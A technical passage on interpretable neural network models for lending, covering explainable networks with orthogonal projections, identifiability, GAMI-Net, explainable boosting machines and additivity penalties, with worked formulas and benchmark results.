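y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂² + 0.5x₃x₄ + 0.3x₅² + noise

The mean squared error on new data was 0.0028, close to the noise variance of 0.0025. Only five of the twenty subnetworks remained active: a straight line for x₁, a parabola each for x₂ and x₅, and two opposite parabolas for x₃x₄, as in the identity. But the separate plots of x₃ and x₄ were flat, because each held the other features at zero. Someone who looked only at those plots would conclude that neither feature mattered.

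A second test used exp(x₁) × sin(x₂), which is not a sum of ridge functions. The network still approximated it closely using two curves, with an error of 0.0122 against a noise variance of 0.01. Vaughan and colleagues therefore distinguish between explaining a fitted function and recovering the process that produced the data. They add that users can't know how far a given network has recovered that process.

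Even the product has more than one representation. Vaughan and colleagues give a general version of the identity:

x₁x₂ = c(ax₁ + bx₂)² − c(ax₁ − bx₂)², with a² + b² = 1 and c = 1/(4ab)

This works for any nonzero a and b. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 fit as well as equal weights do, so two analysts could get identical predictions but report different projections.

### The enhanced explainable neural network

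Yang and colleagues call this original design naive, and their work on architecture constraints adds three requirements: smooth curves, a fixed scale for each curve, and projections at right angles to each other. For the loan model, the formula is:

log-odds of default = μ + β₁h₁(w₁ᵀx) + … + βₖhₖ(wₖᵀx)

Here wⱼᵀx is the projection with weights wⱼ, hⱼ is its curve and βⱼ sets the curve's scale. Training minimises:

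loss + λ₁ × Σⱼ (sum of absolute weights in wⱼ) + λ₂ × Σⱼ |βⱼ| + λ₃ × Σⱼ (average of hⱼ″(z)²)

The λ₁ term encourages each projection to use few features, and the λ₂ term encourages the model to use few curves. The λ₃ term is a roughness penalty based on the second derivative hⱼ″, which is zero for a straight line and large where a curve bends sharply. It discourages wiggles that would be hard for a loan officer to explain.

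Each curve hⱼ must have an average of 0 and an average square of 1 over the data. This normalization is a hard constraint, so training can't violate it to improve the fit. Without it, training could double hⱼ and halve βⱼ, which would leave the predictions unchanged but halve that curve's contribution to the λ₂ penalty. Normalization also puts the curves on the same scale, so the |β| values are comparable. A curve's importance ratio is |βⱼ| divided by their sum.

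Orthogonality is the other hard constraint. It requires WᵀW = I, where W is the matrix with one column of weights per projection and I is the identity matrix. Every column then has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. This stops the network from using two nearly identical projections for one effect.

However, orthogonal weights do not guarantee uncorrelated projections. A projection containing only credit score is orthogonal to one containing only months behind on payments, but borrowers who miss payments tend to have low scores, so a lender may find it hard to separate the two projections' effects.

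An ordinary training step would break the right angles. If it moved (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) and left (0, 1) in place, the two would no longer be perpendicular. Yang and colleagues instead rotate all the projections together, using the Cayley transform. They take the gradient G, which records how the loss changes with each weight, and compute:

A = GWᵀ − WGᵀ

new W = (I + ½τA)⁻¹ (I − ½τA) W

τ is the step size. Transposing A reverses its sign, and for any matrix with that property, the two brackets multiply to give a rotation. With two features, A has zeros on the diagonal and the numbers a and −a in the other corners. If τa = 1, the update turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) into (−0.8, 0.6). Both still have length 1, and they are still at right angles. Real steps are much smaller, and a small enough step also improves the penalised loss.

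This kind of training rarely makes a scale exactly zero, so Yang and colleagues prune the network afterwards. They rank the curves by importance ratio and keep the fewest top-ranked curves that together account for more than 95% or 99% of the total. With ratios of 0.55, 0.30, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01, the 95% rule keeps the first three. They then fix the projections, turn off the two sparsity penalties and retrain the remaining parts, so the useful curves can recover from the shrinkage caused by the λ₂ penalty.

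The penalty on projection weights can also be written as a limit T₁ on the sum of absolute weights in each projection. Because each projection has length 1:

(|w₁| + … + |wₚ|)² = (w₁² + … + wₚ²) + cross-products = 1 + cross-products

The cross-products are terms such as 2|w₁||w₂|, and none can be negative. The sum of absolute weights is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 only if a single weight is non-zero. For example, it is 1 for (1, 0) but 1.4 for (0.6, 0.8). At T₁ = 1, each projection must consist of a single feature, and orthogonality prevents two projections from using the same one. The network becomes a generalized additive model, with a separate curve for each feature. If the designer also forbids curvature, it becomes a generalized linear model. *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees* (2025) instead uses a softmax, a function that turns weights into positive shares adding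 up to 1, to push each unit towards one feature.

### When only one set of components fits

A model is identifiable if only one set of components can produce its fitted function, ignoring trivial differences such as the order of the terms. Yuan (2011), in *On the Identifiability of Additive Index Models*, showed that additive index models can meet this standard if no projection is a weighted sum of the others and at most one ridge function is quadratic. Yang and colleagues use a version that also restricts straight-line ridge functions. They then prove that orthogonal projections allow weaker conditions:

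- at most one ridge function is a straight line;
- if several are quadratic, their coefficients on z² all differ.

Two straight lines break the theorem because they can share the same effect in many ways. Suppose the log-odds depend only on x₁, with a slope of 1. Take two orthogonal projections, z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Then:

z₁/√2 + z₂/√2 = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) = x₁

If x₁ is credit score and x₂ is LTV, one version of the model has a single line for credit score. The other has two lines that both appear to involve LTV, although LTV has no effect. Both versions make the same prediction for every borrower. The first has lower sparsity penalties, which may steer training towards it, but orthogonality alone can't rule out the second.

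Equal quadratic coefficients cause a similar problem, because x₁² + x₂² = z₁² + z₂². The contours of this function are circles, which have no preferred axes, while those of 2x₁² + x₂² are ellipses, whose long and short axes are unique. The proof uses the same idea in more dimensions. The projections are the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, and they are unique except for their signs if the eigenvalues differ.

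The theorem also resolves the ambiguity in the product x₁x₂. The two projections in the identity are orthogonal only if a² = b², which gives the original version. The product is ½z₁² − ½z₂², whose coefficients differ, as the theorem requires.

This uniqueness holds only for a given choice of units. Projections that are orthogonal for standardized LTV and DTI are usually not orthogonal for the original percentages, so a lender that scales its features differently may get different projections. The theorem also applies to the exact function, which the network has to estimate from a finite sample of loans. If several effects are nearly linear over the range of the data, as they may well be in credit models, noise could determine which projections the network finds.

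The constraint also limits what the model can represent. With p features there can be at most p orthogonal projections, so the model is no longer a universal approximator. Even x₁²x₂ is out of reach with two features:

x₁²x₂ = ⅙[(x₁ + x₂)³ − (x₁ − x₂)³ − 2x₂³]

This version uses three directions, but a plane can have at most two mutually orthogonal directions. No pair of orthogonal ridge functions can reproduce x₁²x₂ exactly, however flexible their curves are.

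### Accuracy on six simulated functions

Yang and colleagues tested the network on six functions of ten features, with a correlation of 0.5 between every two features. They repeated each test ten times and measured the mean squared error on 10,000 new cases. The noise had a variance of 1, so even a perfect model would have an error of about 1. These are the results with 10,000 cases for training and validation:

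| True function | Enhanced network | Original network | Ordinary network | Random forest | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four ridge functions, orthogonal | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.023 | 1.239 | 2.600 |
| 2. Three ridge functions, nearly orthogonal | 1.002 | 1.000 | 1.011 | 1.054 | 2.129 |
| 3. Exponential of a bounded curve of two products | 1.003 | 1.009 | 1.012 | 1.057 | 1.361 |
| 4. Exponential of a product, times a square root | 1.030 | 1.035 | 1.030 | 1.089 | 2.118 |
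| 5. Two straight lines plus a ratio | 1.010 | 1.001 | 1.011 | 1.052 | 1.240 |
| 6. Sine times exponential | 1.027 | 1.003 | 1.012 | 1.050 | 1.287 |

In scenario 1, which matches the enhanced network's assumptions, the enhanced network had an error of 1.004, compared with 1.023 for the ordinary network. The gap was larger with only 1,000 cases, where the errors were 1.086 and 1.232. When the constraints suit the data, the network has less to learn from a small sample.

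In scenario 6, the enhanced network's error was 1.027, against 1.003 for the original network, which doesn't enforce orthogonality. The gap was about the same at all four sample sizes, so more data would probably not have closed it. The scenario's function multiplies the sine of one projection by the exponential of another, and these projections are not orthogonal. Approximating this product by a sum probably also requires further directions that overlap with both. However, the original network also lacked the roughness penalty and normalization, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of orthogonality. Yang and colleagues suggest that exact orthogonality may be too strict and propose near-orthogonality for future work.

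The enhanced and original networks were almost equally accurate in scenario 1, but in the plots only the enhanced network recovered all four curves and their projections. The original network split the sine curve between two similar components. In scenario 2, it mixed the straight-line effect into the other curves. Each plot comes from a single repetition, so the plots don't show how often the enhanced network finds the right components.

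### The objection from practical meaning

A year after proposing the enhanced network, Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020) write in *GAMI-Net* that it is usually hard to explain what a projection (a weighted combination of raw features) means in practice, whereas each raw feature has a meaning of its own. They accept that additive index models fit mathematically complex functions better, but consider generalized additive models simpler and more interpretable for real problems. Sudjianto and Zhang later gave the enhanced network three stars for overall interpretability and GAMI-Net, which uses single features and pairs, three and a half.

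The enhanced network's one test on real data also supports the objection. Yang and colleagues trained it on six features to predict which of about seven million LendingClub applications the company had approved. Each of the trained network's projections used a single feature, though this wasn't required, so the result was a generalized additive model. Risk score had the highest importance ratio, at 45.2%, followed by employment length at 21.9%. The enhanced network was more accurate than logistic regression but less accurate than an ordinary neural network. With only six features, there may have been little to combine, but the improvement over logistic regression evidently didn't depend on combining features.

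Phan and colleagues favour projections but acknowledge that people can no longer see each original feature's contribution directly. They therefore rank the original features by their weights across all projections. A lender can see from this ranking which features matter, but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk.

Still, people do use some weighted sums, such as heat indices in public health. In *Constrained groupwise additive index models*, Masselot, Chebana and colleagues (2022) argue that weighted sums usually lack meaning because they mix very different variables and because their weights and curves are unconstrained. In their method, an expert first groups features that belong together. The designer can then require the weights to be positive, follow a certain order or add up to 1. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the projection is a weighted average. The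 designer can also require the curve to have a certain direction or shape.

One application of this method modelled deaths in Montreal on 2,300 summer days, using temperature and humidity on the same day and the two days before. Weights had to be positive and could not increase for earlier days, and deaths could not fall as an index rose. The resulting index of maximum temperatures gave slightly more weight to recent days, and deaths rose steeply once it passed about 32°C. A health official could easily explain that index. Without the constraints, the humidity index gave opposite weights to the same day and the day before, and its curve fluctuated around zero.

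The constrained model also scored slightly better on a criterion that combines fit with simplicity (90.2 versus 90.6, where lower is better). This criterion favors less flexible models and doesn't test accuracy on new data. A lender can't use the method directly to predict default because it doesn't yet handle yes-or-no outcomes, but the lender could impose similar rules on a neural network's projections.

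### Testing a projection before naming it

A projection that passes the right tests can become what Zytek and colleagues call an abstract concept, an idea that users already have. The first test is whether the features belong together. LTV and DTI both describe how heavily a borrower is in debt, so "debt load" is a plausible name for their sum. A projection of credit score, loan amount and application month has no plausible name, even if it predicts well.

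The next test is whether experts accept the exchange rate. The designer should convert the weights to the original units before asking. For the earlier example:

0.8 × (LTV − 75)/15 + 0.6 × (DTI − 35)/10 = 0.053 × LTV + 0.060 × DTI − 6.1

Although LTV has the larger standardized weight, a percentage point of DTI counts for slightly more than a point of LTV. In this projection, five extra points of LTV add as much risk as about 4.4 extra points of DTI. If loan officers find this trade-off absurd, the name "debt load" would mislead them.

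The weights should also stay similar when the designer refits the model on different samples. A good fit does not guarantee this. In *Efficient First-Order Methods for Estimating Generalized Additive Index Models*, Peng, Zhu and Xie (2026) simulated count data from two known projections of four features, then estimated both the projections and the overall function. In the harder of two settings, going from 400 to 2,000 cases cut the function's mean squared error from 0.174 to 0.034. The relative squared error of the weights fell only from 0.73 to 0.33, and reached 0.03 only with 10,000 cases. The true projections overlapped heavily and the method did not encourage sparsity, so a sparse, orthogonal network might need fewer cases.

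Theory partly supports this hope. In a single-index model where only k features matter, *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) describes a training method whose data requirement grows roughly as kˢ, where s depends on the relationship between the projection and the outcome. If s is 2, doubling the number of relevant features roughly quadruples the data required. The total number of features has much less effect on this requirement.

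The result can also depend on where training starts. Palihawadana, Hyndman and Wang (2025), in *Sparse Multiple Index Models for High-dimensional Nonparametric Forecasting*, propose an algorithm that selects features and sorts them into projections automatically. Instead of an L1 penalty, it uses an L0 penalty, which counts the non-zero weights. The documentation for smimodel, an R package that implements the algorithm, includes a simulated example with six candidate features, one of them irrelevant:

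y = (0.9x₀ + 0.6x₁ + 0.45x₃)³ + (0.35x₂ + 0.7x₅)² + noise

From two of three starting points, the algorithm found both groups and almost exactly the right proportions. From the third, it merged all five relevant features into one projection. After a search for better penalty settings, it found the first group again but gave x₂ and x₅ separate curves.

That last error would be hard to detect from accuracy alone. Separate curves miss only the interaction 0.49x₂x₅. Since both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, omitting it adds about 0.0017 to the squared error, compared with a noise variance of 0.01. A designer should therefore try several starting points and penalty settings, and match the projections across runs before comparing them, because their order and signs are arbitrary.

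Weights can be stable across samples and still be wrong. In a simulation, Masselot and colleagues deliberately imposed the wrong order on some weights, and the estimates hardly varied between samples because the constraint kept them near the same wrong values. If a designer uses expert rules to make a projection readable, the stability test should include a version without those rules.

Finally, the lender can try to simplify the projection. The weights of 0.053 and 0.060 are nearly equal, so the lender could replace the weighted sum with LTV + DTI and refit the curve. A borrower with an LTV of 90% and a DTI of 45% would then have a debt load of 135, which anyone can check. The lender should compare this model on new loans with one that gives LTV and DTI separate curves. If the model with separate curves predicts as well, the lender doesn't need the projection.

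## Limiting a neural network to single-feature and pairwise effects

If separate curves for LTV and DTI predict as well as their weighted sum, the lender can build the whole model from named features. The model has a curve for each feature and a surface for each of a few pairs of features, and its architecture allows no other effects. GAMI-Net is a neural network of this kind, designed by Yang and colleagues a year after their enhanced network for projections.

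### What additivity takes away

A network that only adds up single-feature curves is no longer a universal approximator. The simplest function it can't represent is a product. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and vary evenly between 0 and 1. Their product splits into four parts:

x₁x₂ = ¼ + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

The first part is the mean, the next two are main effects and the last is the interaction. At x₁ = 0.8, for example, the product averages 0.4 over all values of x₂. This is 0.15 above the mean of 0.25, and the main effect ½(0.8 − ½) equals that difference.

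Each feature has a variance of 1/12. Each main effect therefore has a variance of ¼ × 1/12 = 1/48, and the interaction has a variance of 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144. The total is 7/144, with 6/7 in the main effects and 1/7 in the interaction. The best additive model reproduces everything except the interaction, so its mean squared error is 1/144, and adding units can't reduce it. The error is largest at the corners. For example, when both features equal 1, the product is 1 but the additive model predicts 0.75.

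These shares depend on the range of the data. If the features vary from −1 to 1 instead, the product averages zero at every value of x₁. It then has no main effects, so an additive model explains none of it.

The functional ANOVA decomposition (from "analysis of variance") splits any function in the same way:

f(x) = μ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + terms with three or more features

fⱼ(xⱼ) = average of f at that value of xⱼ, minus μ

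fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) = average of f at those values of xⱼ and xₖ, minus μ, fⱼ and fₖ

When the features are independent, each term after μ averages zero. The product of any two different terms also averages zero, which makes the terms orthogonal. Their variances then add up to the variance of f, so 6/7 and 1/7 are valid shares of it.

Leaving out interactions among three or more features often loses little. For the function x₁x₂x₃, with each feature between 0 and 1, main effects account for 27/37 of the variance, pairwise interactions for 9/37 and the three-way interaction for only 1/37. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (Hu, Nair and colleagues, 2023) states that low-order interactions capture most of the structure in many areas with tabular data.

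The loss in accuracy was larger in a simulation with independent features and a true function that contained two three-way interactions. With 500,000 cases and a noise variance of 0.25, the mean squared error was 0.337 for XGBoost, which can fit interactions of any order, and 0.553 for GAMI-Net. When the features had a correlation of 0.5, GAMI-Net had the lower error, 0.335 against 0.386, because lower-order effects could then approximate part of the three-way interactions.

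Hu and colleagues also warn that the decomposition may not resemble the formula that produced the data. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and centred on zero, the decomposition splits |x₁| × x₂ into a straight-line main effect for x₂ and an interaction. The effect of x₂ still depends on x₁, even though its main effect is a straight line.

### One subnetwork for each effect

A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs. The basic version has no interactions between features. Training adjusts all the networks at once, whereas boosting adds components one at a time, as Buckmann and Potjagailo (2025) explain in *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*.

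Leaving out pairwise effects can make a model much less accurate. Yang and colleagues predicted hourly bike rentals, where the effect of the time of day differs between working days and weekends. An additive model made of smooth single-feature curves had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 100 rentals. GAMI-Net, which also allows pairwise effects, had an RMSE of 54, and XGBoost had an RMSE of 42.

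GAMI-Net's formula is:

g(expected outcome) = μ + Σ hⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

For loan defaults, g converts the probability to log-odds. Each hⱼ is a subnetwork with one input, and each fⱼₖ is a subnetwork with two. By default, a subnetwork has five hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, or about 6,700 weights and constants for a single feature. A plot of output against input shows everything a single-feature subnetwork does, so nobody has to read its weights. A categorical feature has only one constant per category. GAMI-Net centres every effect on zero, so a curve's height shows how far that feature value moves the prediction from the average.

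### Sparsity, heredity and marginal clarity

Three constraints keep the number of plots down and their meanings separate. The first is sparsity. GAMI-Net measures each main effect by its variance over the n rows of data:

D(hⱼ) = Σ hⱼ(xⱼ)² / (n − 1)

It does the same for interactions, and removes the effects that vary least.

Heredity limits which interactions may enter. If S₁ is the set of features whose main effects remain in the model, the two usual versions are:

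weak heredity: the pair (j, k) may enter only if j or k is in S₁

strong heredity: the pair (j, k) may enter only if both j and k are in S₁

GAMI-Net uses weak heredity. If five of 20 main effects remain, weak heredity leaves 85 of the 190 pairs to test, while strong heredity would leave 10. The rule saves time, but it can exclude a real interaction. For example, the product of two features that vary from −1 to 1 has no main effects, so GAMI-Net would probably prune both main effects and never test the pair.

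Marginal clarity addresses the fact that main effects and interactions can absorb each other. In the decomposition of x₁x₂, a network could halve the main effect of x₁ and put the missing ¼(x₁ − ½) into the interaction. The predictions would stay the same, but the curve for x₁ would look half as steep. GAMI-Net discourages this with a penalty on each interaction and its parent main effects:

Ω(hⱼ, fⱼₖ) = |(1/n) Σ hⱼ(xⱼ) fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)|

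With plenty of data, this is zero for the original split and 1/192 for the altered one. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times the sum of these penalties.

The penalty compares an interaction only with the main effect that the network has fitted, so it can fail to detect a main effect contained in the interaction. If the interaction contained the whole main effect of x₁, h₁ would be zero everywhere and so would Ω. The penalty could also fail to detect a symmetrical U-shaped effect of x₁ in the interaction if the fitted main effect were a straight line. GAMI-Net reduces these risks by fitting the main effects first.

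### Training and pruning in three stages

GAMI-Net sets aside a fifth of the training data for validation and proceeds in three stages:

1. It trains all the main-effect subnetworks together, with the interactions held at zero, and then prunes the weak ones.
2. It looks for interactions in the residuals that the main effects leave. It trains the 20 strongest candidates together while the main effects stay fixed, then prunes again.
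3. It retrains all the remaining subnetworks together, because pruning and the fixed main effects may have distorted the estimates.

GAMI-Net finds candidate interactions with a quick test called FAST. For each pair of features, FAST divides the data into four quadrants using one cut point per feature, then fits a constant to the residuals in each quadrant. It tries a grid of cut points and ranks the pairs by how much the error falls. This works well for an interaction such as extra risk for borrowers with a credit score below 640 and a loan-to-value ratio above 90%, because those borrowers all fall in one quadrant. Wave-like interactions are harder to detect because the ups and downs within a quadrant cancel out. In Hu and colleagues' simulations with correlated features, FAST missed both interactions that involved sine waves.

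The same rule decides how many main effects and how many interactions stay. GAMI-Net adds effects one at a time, from the largest variance to the smallest, and records the validation loss after each. It keeps the smallest number s for which:

lossₛ ≤ (1 + η) × lowest loss, with η = 0.01 by default

Suppose the loss is 0.500 with no effects, 0.420 after adding the credit score, 0.380 after delinquency status and 0.363 after LTV. It then falls to 0.361 with DTI and 0.360 with the age of the loan, and rises to 0.362 with the application month. The limit is 1.01 × 0.360 = 0.3636, so GAMI-Net keeps only the credit score, delinquency status and LTV. The loss is 0.003 higher than with the first five effects, but the reader has two fewer plots to study.

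A tolerance of 1% can be as large as the difference between competing models. On a million mortgage records, Hu and colleagues measured a loss of 0.0460 for GAMI-Net and 0.0455 for the best of the other interpretable models, a difference of about 1%. A lender should therefore look at the whole sequence of losses before accepting the default tolerance.

### Reading the plots and importance ratios

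GAMI-Net plots the effect of each numerical feature as a line, each categorical feature as bars and each interaction as a heatmap. To explain one prediction, a reader finds the borrower's position on every plot and adds up the values.

Each effect also has an importance ratio, its variance divided by the sum of all the effects' variances. For x₁x₂, the ratios are 3/7 for each main effect and 1/7 for the interaction. Because these ratios compare squares, they make small effects look even smaller than they would under the enhanced network's ratios, which compare the sizes of the curves directly.

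Effects that apply to few borrowers also get low ratios. In the mortgage data, only 0.2% of the records were in late delinquency. If this status added 3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of default by about 20, the variance of its contribution would be only 0.018. A credit-score curve whose contributions have a standard deviation of 0.6 has a variance of 0.36, 20 times as much. A lender that pruned by importance alone could therefore remove the feature that matters most for its most troubled loans.

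In the bike rental model, the hour of the day had the highest importance ratio, 39.2%, and its curve peaked at around 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. This curve averages over working days and days off, so to find the effect of the hour on a Sunday morning, a reader must also add the value from the heatmap of hour and working day. The model kept 9 of 12 main effects and all 20 candidate interactions. Each of the 29 plots is readable, but few people could keep them all in mind.

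### Explainable boosting machines and their steps

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, uses the same formula as GAMI-Net but builds each effect from shallow decision trees. The first tree splits only on one feature, such as the credit score. The next splits only on LTV and fits the error that remains, and so on through all the features. The algorithm repeats this cycle many times. Each tree makes only a small correction, so the order of the features has little influence. The algorithm then adds up all the trees for each feature to get its curve. In a second phase, it uses FAST to choose pairs of features and cycles through them in the same way, fitting trees that split on both features.

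Each tree in an EBM predicts a constant between its cut points, so the model's curves are step functions. Yang and colleagues compared EBM with GAMI-Net on data about whether a bank's clients opened a term deposit. The EBM's curve for age fluctuated sharply above 80, and they found it hard to explain why a client's response should change so much between 80 and 90. GAMI-Net's curves are continuous, and replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function also removes the kinks.

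Step functions are accurate when the real process has thresholds, such as a lending rule that changes at a loan-to-value ratio of 80%. Concrete strength, which depends on curing time and the ratio of water to cement, may be another case. In *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026), a sum of one-split trees had a mean squared error of 32.3 on concrete samples, compared with 48.0 for the best additive neural network and 64.2 for an ordinary network with all interactions.

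Surfaces can be harder to read than curves. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces in EBMs and similar models are often too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike instead makes each surface a single smooth hill or valley, with a position, height, widths and tilt learned in training. With 15 such surfaces, the model's error in predicting bike rentals was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for an EBM without interactions and 49.4 for one with them. On California house prices, the model was less accurate than even the EBM without interactions.

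### When effects absorb each other

Unlike GAMI-Net, an EBM has no clarity penalty. On the bank data, the sum of Ω over all interactions was 1.02 for the EBM and 0.03 for GAMI-Net, although their accuracy was almost the same.

Software can correct the split between main effects and interactions after training, a step called purification. It fits an additive model to each interaction surface, subtracts the resulting curves from the surface and adds them to the main effects. An EBM's users can therefore get clearly separated effects too, without changing the model's predictions.

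On mortgage data, Hu and colleagues compared GAMI-Net and an EBM with their own method, GAMI-Lin-T, which fits straight lines within tree branches and purifies the result. The three models' AUCs were between 0.850 and 0.856. The main effect of the prediction horizon (how far ahead the model forecasts) was steeper in GAMI-Lin-T than in the other two, where part of the horizon's effect had ended up in its interaction with early delinquency. A risk manager who looked only at the main-effect plots would think that the horizon affected the models' predictions differently.

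### When features are correlated

Contributions can also shift from one main effect to another. Suppose a model includes both LTV at the start of the loan and LTV today, and the two nearly always move together. Adding a curve to the first effect and subtracting it from the second leaves almost every prediction unchanged. Statisticians call this concurvity. One training run could show risk rising steeply with the original LTV and falling with the current one, and another could show the reverse. Marginal clarity can't prevent this, because it compares main effects only with interactions.

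Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, found contradictory curves of this sort for temperature and "feels like" temperature in neural additive models of bike rentals. They suspect the curves compensated for interactions the models could not represent. Concurvity seems at least as likely an explanation, since the two features measure nearly the same thing.

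Correlation between features also makes main effects hard to separate from interactions. If x₁ and x₂ are almost equal, x₁x₂ is almost x₁², and a model that fits main effects first will attribute part of the interaction to a curved main effect. GAMI-Net can correct this when it retrains everything at the end, but an EBM does not refit its main effects. Hu and colleagues compared the two using a function with 45 interactions and 500,000 cases. With independent features, the mean squared error was 0.259 for GAMI-Net and 0.263 for the EBM. With a correlation of 0.5, it was 0.266 for GAMI-Net and 0.690 for the EBM.

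Retraining doesn't help if FAST missed an interaction. On another function with correlated features, both models missed two of the eight true interactions because pairs that only resembled the strongest interactions ranked higher. GAMI-Lin-T found all eight by repeating the main-effect and interaction stages. Its designers ran the comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

A lender can reduce these problems by removing near-duplicate features before training. It can also fit the model in two different ways and compare the curves. Di Cecco compared curves from several neural and tree-based methods on California house prices. The curves agreed where data were plentiful and diverged in the sparse tails. Di Cecco concludes that if two methods disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not converged. Agreement is weaker evidence when features are strongly correlated, because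 methods that are all biased toward smooth curves may split the effect between those features in the same arbitrary way.

### GAMI-Net's own tests

Yang and colleagues tested GAMI-Net on a synthetic function with 100 features, of which 94 were irrelevant:

y = 8(x₁ − ½)² + 0.1 exp(4 − 8x₂) + 3 sin(2πx₃x₄) + a curved ridge in x₅ and x₆ + noise

The noise had a standard deviation of 1, so even a perfect model would have an RMSE of about 1. With evenly distributed features, the results on new data were:

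| Model | RMSE with 1,000 cases | RMSE with 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| GAMI-Net | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| XGBoost | 2.38 | 1.63 |
| EBM | 2.59 | 1.80 |
| Smooth additive model, no interactions | 3.00 | 2.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 3.20 | 2.62 |

With 10,000 cases, GAMI-Net kept only the correct six main effects and two interactions. In the formula, x₃ to x₆ appear only in interactions, but they have main effects in the functional ANOVA sense, as x₁ and x₂ do in the product x₁x₂. The EBM kept all 100 main effects and 20 interactions, and the true effects made up only about 80% of its total importance.

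This test comes from the GAMI-Net paper, and it favours GAMI-Net in two ways. The function is smooth, which suits GAMI-Net's continuous curves better than the EBM's steps, and the 94 irrelevant features give an advantage to a model that prunes them. The GAMI-Net paper also left most of the EBM's settings at their defaults.

They then varied the clarity penalty and removed the heredity rule. The clarity sum below adds up Ω for all interactions, so lower is clearer:

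| Version | Synthetic RMSE | Synthetic clarity sum | Bank AUC | Bank clarity sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 1.044 | 0.0003 | 0.919 | 0.002 |
| λ = 0.1 | 1.058 | 0.0002 | 0.933 | 0.028 |
| λ = 0.01 | 1.056 | 0.0006 | 0.934 | 0.074 |
| λ = 0.0001 | 1.072 | 0.0037 | 0.933 | 1.509 |
| No heredity rule | 1.045 | 0.0002 | 0.933 | 0.031 |

On the bank data, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 cut the clarity sum by a factor of about 50 without lowering the AUC. Raising it to 1 lowered the AUC by more than a percentage point. A designer can therefore increase λ until accuracy starts to fall.

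Removing the heredity rule made almost no difference, but the synthetic test couldn't have shown the rule's drawback. Every interacting feature in the synthetic function also has a main effect, so the rule never excluded a true interaction. A harder test would include an interaction between two features that have no main effects.

On 20 more regression datasets, GAMI-Net had a lower error than the EBM on at least 11 and a higher error on at least 6. Many of the gaps were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and GAMI-Net's designers say it is hard to predict which model will do better in practice. GAMI-Net's advantage with irrelevant features did not carry over to the widest dataset, which had 266 features and on which the EBM had a slightly lower error.

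### Letting a larger model nominate the interactions

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces FAST with a method called TabDistill. It uses TabPFN, a large neural network that was trained only on synthetic tables and can predict outcomes for a new table without further training. For each row, TabDistill hides different combinations of features from TabPFN and uses the changes in its predictions to identify which features act jointly. It then passes the groups of features that appear most often across the rows to an EBM. Only the EBM makes the final predictions, so the model remains readable. However, the groups may contain three features, and a single heatmap can't show a three-way interaction.

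The researchers ranked nine ways of choosing interactions on 79 datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 features. TabDistill had a better average rank than FAST, at 3.5 versus 4.6 on regression and 3.1 versus 3.8 on classification. However, ranks don't show how much accuracy improved, and seven of the nine methods were variants of TabDistill. Nine features form only 36 pairs, so a lender with such a small table could test them all. A better way of choosing interactions would be more valuable for tables with many features, which the study did not include.

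### Adding up blocks of features

Buckmann and Potjagailo, economists at the Bank of England, describe models that add up whole groups of features:

prediction = f₁(block 1) + f₂(block 2) + … + fₘ(block m)

Features can interact freely within a block but not across blocks. An expert chooses the blocks so that each represents a named concept. Chen and Ye use the same structure when they treat late payments jointly in a credit model.

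One model of UK inflation has five blocks: the long-run trend, global demand, global supply, domestic demand and domestic supply. Sign constraints distinguish demand from supply. The model forecast as accurately as a random forest, and its output is a chart of how much each block contributed to inflation each month. A model of US Treasury bond returns used separate subnetworks for groups of inputs such as housing and the labour market. It did at least as well as an unrestricted network, which suggests that interactions between the groups mattered little.

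Readers need a post-hoc method to see what happens inside a block, and Buckmann and Potjagailo suggest Shapley values. The choice of blocks can also exclude an important interaction. A lender might sensibly put the credit score in a "borrower" block and LTV in a "property" block, but the model then couldn't add extra risk for borrowers with both a low score and a high LTV.

### Encouraging additivity with a loss

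A designer can also start with an ordinary network and penalise its interactions during training. Di Cecco does this with a simple test. Take the predictions for two borrowers, swap their credit scores and predict again. In an additive model, the sum of the two predictions stays the same, because the same contributions have only changed places. In symbols, for feature i:

Qᵢ = f(x) + f(x′) − f(x with x′ᵢ) − f(x′ with xᵢ)

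For the product x₁x₂ and the points (0.2, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.9), the sum is 0.78 before the swap and 0.42 after it, so Q is 0.36. Training adds λ times the average of Q² to the loss.

On California house prices, a λ of 0.1 removed 91% of the interaction by this measure, while the mean squared error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing nearly all of the interaction raised the error to 0.470. On a small red wine dataset, moderate penalties reduced the error in all ten repetitions, probably because the network had been fitting interactions that were only noise.

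The network is almost additive, so its curves are approximate, and the penalty covers only swaps between borrowers in the data. Di Cecco argues that smooth curves with a small remaining interaction may be easier to understand than an exactly additive model whose curves become jagged to compensate. The measured size of that interaction shows how far to trust the curves. Di Cecco advises against choosing λ by accuracy alone, because the search will lower the penalty wherever interactions improve accuracy.

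### Limiting information instead of interactions

Murphy and Bassett leave interactions completely free and restrict what the network can know about each feature. Every feature passes through its own encoder, which turns its value into a noisy signal, and an ordinary network then combines the signals. Training minimises:

prediction error + β × Σ (information passed on about each feature)

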